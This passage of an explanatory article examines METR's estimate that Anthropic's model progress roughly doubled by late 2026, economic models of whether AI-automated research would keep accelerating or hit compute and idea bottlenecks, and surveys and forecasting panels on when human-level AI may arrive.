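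To convert labour uplift into the pace of progress, Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. On these assumptions, eight times as much code amounts to a labour uplift of 2.83, which speeds up research by a factor of only 1.77 if compute is unchanged.

A reader who replied to Kwa raised a problem that adjusting for code quality would not fix. In the reader's own work, AI made it possible to test more product ideas, but the share that turned out to be good stayed about the same. Testing more ideas still yields more good ones, but only if people have enough worthwhile ideas to test.

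### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring the models directly avoids much of this uncertain arithmetic. On November 5, 2026, METR published the most thorough outside study of the question so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company, finishing on October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR had scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to test them itself.

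METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise the same pace as before. Adding more unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible.

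The interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in the models' scores, not the choice of models or method. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies among the tasks, the result ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The benchmarks also have few hard questions left. Taken alone, the AECI is good evidence that progress sped up, but it can't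 reliably show whether the pace doubled.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company's models can improve faster because it has more chips, more staff or a lucky idea. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot to the faster improvement in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a statement from Anthropic that supports this view. The company attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. It had interviewed the people involved, who had made the advances without significant help from the weaker models of the time.

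METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

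In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right given how badly developers judged their own speed in its 2025 trial. The polls are still compatible with a doubled pace, because Cotra (2026) estimates with great uncertainty in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling could require a labour uplift of about ten.

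Most of the AI contribution that METR describes comes from people using AI to get more done. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered and list the kinds of evidence involved, which included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that AI was speeding up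 the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, the one that matters most for recursive self-improvement, so readers have to take it as the opinion of well-informed people. METR says that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Outsiders can still examine the AECI analysis, including its alternative assumptions and wide range of results.

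There are reasons to give that judgement some weight. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that, midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety.

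In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company's staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier work had found that people answer such questions badly.

### Has the pace doubled?

The difference between 1.8 and 2.2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions are both met: it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automated research could plausibly be the cause.

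Anthropic's statements moved closer to that threshold during 2026. In April it described the acceleration as "well short" of a doubling. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below two, that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

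METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed it. The policy's wording favours that reading, since AI only has to be a plausible cause. METR's central figures would fall short on a stricter test that counted only the part of the speed-up that AI produced, because going from 1.2 times the old pace to twice the old pace is an increase by a factor of about 1.7.

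## Would AI-driven research keep accelerating or run into limits?

The explosion that Good predicted from self-improving AI depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than improvements become harder to find. Economists who study research use a short equation to weigh these two effects.

### A condition for acceleration

Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

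growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is below one, doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

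growth rate of A = k · A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. If they are equal, software improves at a steady exponential rate, and if λ is smaller, each improvement leaves the next one further away. Every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the one before. These are the results if the first doubling takes a year:

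| Doubling | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 7.9 months | 22.4 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 27.6 months |

In the first case, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Real systems would reach some other limit before then. In the second case, progress keeps slowing, but the software still becomes 32 times better in just under eight years.

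### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can't easily measure λ and β separately, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows at a steady rate, the extra effort must exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The ratio then equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. A ratio above 1 means fully automated research would accelerate.

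Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an early estimate in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They found that software was probably improving faster than the number of human researchers in the field was growing, which puts the ratio of the two growth rates above 1.

Companies have also been adding chips for experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count both and assume that research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They also collect estimates of how fast algorithms improve, which differ widely. Dividing each by a tripling of inputs, on a logarithmic scale, gives these ratios:

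| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of frontier models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining (the paper's choice) | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The paper's own choice is exactly on the boundary. Inputs may also now be growing more than threefold, which would lower every figure in the last column. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

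Another weakness of the basic equation is that it assumes enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) avoids this by treating capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) separately from efficiency (how much of that work a chip can do). Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

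Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Each has to exceed 1 for an explosion. In simulations that varied every input within its uncertainty, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. So the 49% mostly reflects how little anyone outside the companies knows about efficiency. The model also leaves out experiment compute, which could lower the odds considerably.

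All this assumes that AI does the research alone or is on its way to doing so. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the present loop, in which people still take part, already sustains itself. With their values, it does if each extra point on the ECI raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

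Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, assuming that AI gave no uplift at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a fourfold uplift 16 points later. They think fourfold is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising. The threshold is at least as uncertain as the ratio used to calculate it. With the table's ratio of 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a 9% gain would exceed it.

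### Combining researchers and chips

Research effort needs people or AI systems to think of ideas and write code, and it needs experiment compute to test the ideas. The simplest way to combine them is the Cobb-Douglas formula:

R = L^γ · K^(1−γ)

L is labour, K is experiment compute, and γ is labour's share of the work. More labour always increases research effort, but by less and less if K stays the same. With γ at 0.5, doubling the research effort takes four times the labour.

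This makes the condition for acceleration stricter. If AI labour grows in proportion to A while experiment compute stays fixed, research accelerates only when γλ is larger than β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same formula for technological progress in general and sets γ to 0.7, because labour makes up about 70% of American spending on research and development. The ratio λ/β then has to exceed 1.43 instead of 1. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the accelerating case in the first table, research no longer accelerates once γ is 0.7. AI research uses far more computing than most research, so its γ is probably lower and the required λ/β higher.

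Bottleneck models are more pessimistic. They add a number σ for how easily labour and compute can replace each other, with Cobb-Douglas as the case σ = 1. When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, however much labour there is. This table shows how many times research effort grows if labour and compute start with equal weight and only labour increases:

| Increase in labour | σ = 1 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 |
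|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16 | 2 |

A tenfold increase in labour has nearly the same effect whether σ is 1 or 0.8. The difference becomes large only with bigger increases, so we can't tell from an early speed-up where the limit is.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If a company responds by buying much more compute per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. On this basis, the paper puts σ at 2.58, which implies no bottleneck.

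They then assumed that research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. These models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. This version gave a σ of about zero, which means extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find over time, in which case human researchers could have produced one without AI.

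The data can't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took this figure from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

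### What a doubled pace requires

Cotra uses METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled to estimate how much AI is speeding up the researchers. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Training compute did not start growing faster, so the entire increase must come from algorithms. If algorithms used to account for half of all progress, they must now be improving three times as fast, and if they accounted for two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for the speedup from AI.

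Cotra then assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally. Algorithmic progress therefore rises with the square root of labour, so when the faster pace began, the labour uplift had to be the square of the speed-up, between 4 and 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today's uplift is 10.

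The calculation is sound, but squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure, and METR's estimates of the acceleration vary widely. Lifland and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.7 to AI. For a range of possible starting figures, Cotra's method gives these uplifts:

| Overall pace | Uplift if algorithms were half of progress | Uplift if algorithms were two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 3.2 | 2.6 |
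| 1.7 times | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 times | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 times | 25 | 16 |

The required uplift also depends on γ, labour's weight in the formula. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, the uplift must be 2.7 to 4.8 if γ is 0.7, or 5.7 to 15.6 if γ is 0.4.

The most questionable assumption is that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate, since METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If labour and experiment compute both rose to 2.5 times their usual level, algorithms would improve 2.5 times as fast, and the labour uplift would be 2.5 instead of about 6. Tadepalli calculates that a proportional increase in compute would bring AI's share of the acceleration below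 50%, whereas METR guessed 80%.

Cotra's final adjustment, from 4–9 to 10, looks small if the faster pace has lasted long. To keep algorithms improving 2.5 times as fast as before, research effort has to grow 2.5 times as fast. If effort used to triple each year, it now has to grow by a factor of 3^2.5, or 15.6, each year. Hiring and new chips still supply a factor of 3, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of 5.2. If labour's exponent is one half, the labour uplift would have to grow 27-fold in a year, or 2.3-fold every three months.

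At that rate an uplift of 6 would pass 10 within two months. A figure of 10 therefore fits only if AI has been the main cause for only a short time, or if the difficulty of finding new ideas has recently been rising more slowly than before. The first possibility is consistent with METR's view that factors other than AI contributed a lot in late 2025.

### Three links in the loop

A doubled pace doesn't by itself mean that progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes two conclusions that people often conflate: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson considers the METR report strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second. The second conclusion depends on a loop with three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases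 total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. The strengths of the stages multiply, so one weak stage can stop the acceleration.

Davidson now thinks the stage from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed. Anthropic gained a great deal of research labour from a rise in capability equal to about two years of earlier progress. This gain may still not be enough. Two years at the industry's recent pace is about 30 ECI points, and an uplift that rose from 1 to 10 over that range would have grown by an average of about 8% per point. This is well below the 15% Cunningham and colleagues calculated, although the most recent points may have contributed much more than the average.

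Davidson only slightly revised his estimate for the stage from labour to total effort. Progress sped up although training compute did not grow faster, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. Davidson first wrote in the post that this finding "rules out" strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse, but he softened the claim within six days. The softer wording is right, particularly if Anthropic gave its researchers more experiment compute.

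Davidson thinks the link from research effort to capability is a bit stronger than he had assumed, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress being easier to make. Sceptics who accept that progress sped up but doubt that AI caused it have to conclude that research effort produces more progress than expected, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster.

Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way", and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project. He adds that fully automating AI research would make progress much faster even if it never accelerated again. The first version of the post put this one-time speedup at two to three times.

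### Where the loop could stall

A research note for METR (2026), which shares two authors with *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The objections to that scenario are still serious.

Compute could become the limit later. At first, AI removes delays that have nothing to do with chips, such as the days a researcher spends writing code for an experiment. After that, good ideas have to wait for large tests, and coming up with ideas faster doesn't shorten the tests. Davidson finds this the most plausible kind of bottleneck, with compute capping progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

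One reply is that better researchers need less compute. Whitfill and Wu note that such researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. A company that can predict a large model's behaviour from tests a thousandth of its size can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. But this raises the limit only once, unless AI keeps getting better at such predictions.

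A second reply is that if extra researchers would have been useful when companies had a hundredth of today's chips, companies should now have room for far more labour before chips hold them back. This argument works if experiments need a fixed amount of compute, but not if they have to grow along with the models. Companies can also buy more chips with revenue from better models, though building data centres takes much longer than improving software.

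Some algorithms may work only at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T. After that, capability can't rise until the company trains with more compute, however much the algorithms improve. The estimates of 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 for frontier models suggest that algorithmic gains depend partly on scale. METR's findings provide little evidence about this limit, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing during the acceleration.

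But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train large models. They had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of a fixed amount of compute. If chips became the constraint, AI researchers could look for such methods, and nobody knows how many there are.

Ideas also run out. Developers can remove duplicated text from their training data or correct the balance between model size and data only once. Code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast on that chip. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI could make this worse by quickly using up the improvements it can find, leaving only those beyond its ability.

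The feedback equation already includes this effect, in β, so it isn't an additional reason for progress to slow. The historical record shows only that progress slows if research effort stops growing. With automated research, effort grows whenever the software improves, and the outcome depends on the ratio, for which published estimates fall on both sides of 1. However, those estimates assume that ideas will keep getting harder to find at the historical rate, and a low ceiling on progress could end that pattern abruptly.

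The last objection concerns research that nobody can check quickly, such as the design of a new model architecture. AI is likely to improve some parts of training much faster than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a growth spurt that fades. Suppose training has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, and even infinite efficiency would cut it by only 50%.

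This limit depends on how much of the work AI can't do and how well extra work on other tasks can make up for it. In Tadepalli's model, automating half of all research tasks could raise research output to at most about 6 times what people achieve alone, even with unlimited computing. Automating 90% raises that ceiling to about 370 times. Research could therefore accelerate greatly before reaching a limit, even if people still had to do a few of the tasks. These figures rely on Tadepalli's estimate of how well more work on some tasks can compensate for less on others. If it can't compensate at all, the ceiling at 90% is 10 times.

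Progress might also become extremely fast only in coding, mathematics and other work with checkable results, and stay slow elsewhere. Advances in those areas could still help in others. For example, an AI researcher trying to raise benchmark scores might discover an efficient way for models to keep learning after release, which would help with the work they are now worst at.

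## When do AI researchers and forecasting panels expect human-level AI?

The equations for self-improvement give a date only with inputs that nobody has measured well. A simpler method is to ask people who know the field, which researchers have done every few years since 2012. Their answers hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, but in little more than a year after that, the expected date for human-level AI became 13 years earlier.

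### Five surveys and one sudden shift

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, shortly before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied, most of whom had attended conferences on AGI or on the philosophy and theory of AI. The rest belonged to a Greek AI association or were among the field's 100 most-cited authors. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were around 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

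In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, and four colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. They contacted 1,634 researchers and 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a much harder milestone than Müller and Bostrom's because it covers every task. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061.

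The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* drew on the same two conferences but used an easier milestone, AI able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The combined forecast was 2060. When some of the 2016 respondents answered again, their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, when it added authors from four more venues. The percentages in the table are response rates, and the dates are the years in which the forecast probability reaches 50%.

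| Survey | Respondents | HLMI or nearest equivalent | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | 2040–2050 | – |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 524 (20%) | 2060 | – |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a date about as early as the one from 2023, but those two rows alone don't show that nothing changed in a decade. The earlier respondents were dating an easier milestone, and many of them had attended conferences on AGI, so they were unlikely to think AGI was centuries away.

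The AI Impacts surveys are a better guide to change because they used the same definition of HLMI each time. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022. The wait had shortened by little more than the six years that had passed, even though AlphaZero and GPT-3 both appeared in that time. The 2022 survey closed on August 3, about four months before ChatGPT came out. The expected date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, and 13 years of that shift came after the 2022 survey.

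Adding new venues doesn't explain the drop. Authors from the two original conferences made up 58% of respondents in 2023, and their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample.

Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or assembling Lego from instructions, the expected date came one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were less than a decade away, so a year matters, but it is a smaller share of the wait than the 13 years out of 37 for HLMI. Since 2016, the HLMI date has moved earlier, while the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in that year's survey have moved later. Respondents therefore probably don't work out their HLMI date from particular tasks. It seems to reflect a general impression of how fast the field is moving, which changed in the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

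Respondents' views of what would follow HLMI hardly changed. Grace and colleagues presented the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument about even odds of being broadly correct. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI stayed at 10%. The estimate for within thirty years rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in both later surveys.

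In 2024 AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers. The title of its 2026 paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that expected dates moved earlier again.

### How one survey produced both 2047 and 2116

Machines should become able to do every task (HLMI) and every occupation (FAOL) at nearly the same time, but the 2023 forecasts for the two are 69 years apart. The gap was larger in the 2016 and 2022 forecasts.

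Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so a difference in expertise can't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues point to two differences in presentation that might. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

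The assumption about disruption could explain a 69-year gap only if respondents thought a disaster quite likely. The list of occupations seems a better explanation. Someone who has just pictured a robot performing surgery, and then tried to think of something even harder to automate, has a specific obstacle in mind. Respondents can answer a question about "every task" without imagining any such case. If so, the FAOL answers reflect more thought about the difficulties, although vivid examples can also make people too pessimistic.

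A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents received probabilities and had to supply years, and the other half received years and had to supply probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians:

| What respondents had to supply | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
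| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers who supplied years gave HLMI even odds within 20 years, while those who supplied probabilities gave it even odds within 40. A newspaper could therefore report the typical researcher's date as 2043 or 2063 for HLMI, or 2093 for FAOL, and each date would accurately summarize part of the survey.

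The shift toward earlier dates after 2022 holds despite this problem. When Grace and colleagues combined the answers within each format, the format that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years for HLMI, still shorter than the 37 years from both formats together in 2022. The change between surveys is therefore more trustworthy than any single date, as long as the wording distorts the answers in about the same way each time.

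### Turning thousands of answers into one date

Each respondent gave only three points, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points to get a probability for every year. They then averaged the probabilities for each year and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

Using the median instead of the average can change the result a lot. Suppose three researchers give chances of 1%, 5% and 90% for human-level AI by 2040, and 5%, 95% and 99% by 2100. The average is 32% for 2040 and 66% for 2100, while the median is 5% and 95%. A confident minority can raise the average for early years, and a doubtful minority can lower it for later ones.

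Adamczewski compared the published method with one that uses the median and merges the HLMI and FAOL answers:

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's calculation gives FAOL even odds by 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The average probability doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a minority of respondents gave FAOL a low probability even centuries from now. No respondent needs to have made a prediction for 2843 itself.

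Averaging the years themselves would be worse. The mean answer for when FAOL would have a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. Another common method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme probabilities. It combines 0.1% and 10% into 1%, where the ordinary average gives about 5%. But a single respondent at 0% makes the combined figure zero, and for nearly every year many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%.

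The curves also introduce errors, because the formula Grace and colleagues used has only two adjustable numbers and generally can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. Adamczewski found that more flexible curves, which match all three points, make little difference to the combined dates.

The merged date of 2073 is not a correction of 2047. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the average here, and merging HLMI with FAOL gives a date between two answers that can't both be right. The merged date is useful mainly because, as Adamczewski found, the HLMI date has had far more publicity than the FAOL date.

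Researchers also disagree more than any single date can show. In the merged data, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For FAOL alone, estimates of the chance by the end of the century cluster near 0% and near 100%, and the average falls between the two clusters, where there are relatively few responses.

### Who answers, and how much can they know?

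About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't reply. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions, Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the survey's content in the invitation. They found no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts and campaigners did not dominate the survey, but its widely quoted dates come mostly from people who hadn't given the question much thought.

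Forecasts depend heavily on who is asked. In all three AI Impacts surveys, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey for the Summit on Existential Security. The middle half of their median dates for AGI ran from about 2032 to 2037. In Adamczewski's merged data from 2023, the corresponding range for full automation runs from before 2048 to after 2103. The definitions differ and the data were collected two years apart, but much of the gap probably comes from surveying a small community whose members read each other's work and talk to each other.

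A 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for the field, reported a result that sounds much more sceptical. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This opinion about a method doesn't imply a late date for AGI, since a respondent could expect somebody to find a better method within five years. "Current approaches" is also vague. Researchers might disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a current approach or the new idea that scaling had lacked.

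Other surveys have asked about attitudes. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The UCL team treated the answers as a record of how researchers see the risks, not as predictions.

In November, Sandle (2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, but the increase would make equal sense if researchers now think advanced AI is close or if their forecast dates are unchanged and they worry more about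 the consequences.

There is little evidence that AI researchers are good at forecasting AI. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that subject experts in other fields have often predicted poorly. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems, but by autumn 2026 it was already producing many such theorems.

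Averaging AI researchers' forecasts can cancel out errors that fall in different directions, but the researchers probably share many of the same errors. They read the same papers and try the same products, and the 13-year shift in their combined date over fourteen months suggests that their views move together.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

Forecasting panels address some of these weaknesses by surveying the same people repeatedly and including forecasters with a record of accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025. Its experts are AI scientists, people from the industry, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who have proven accurate in forecasting tournaments.

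The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and repeated a question from the first. Panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

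Because the same people answered twice, newcomers can't account for the change. The averages also don't show that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by as much. After nine months of rapid progress, superforecasters had changed their views more than experts had. They had more to correct, since Todd found that they had underestimated recent progress by more than AI experts had.

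The same round asked about AGI. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th percentile of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost at most five times as much to run as human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then estimated the year, assuming this would happen.

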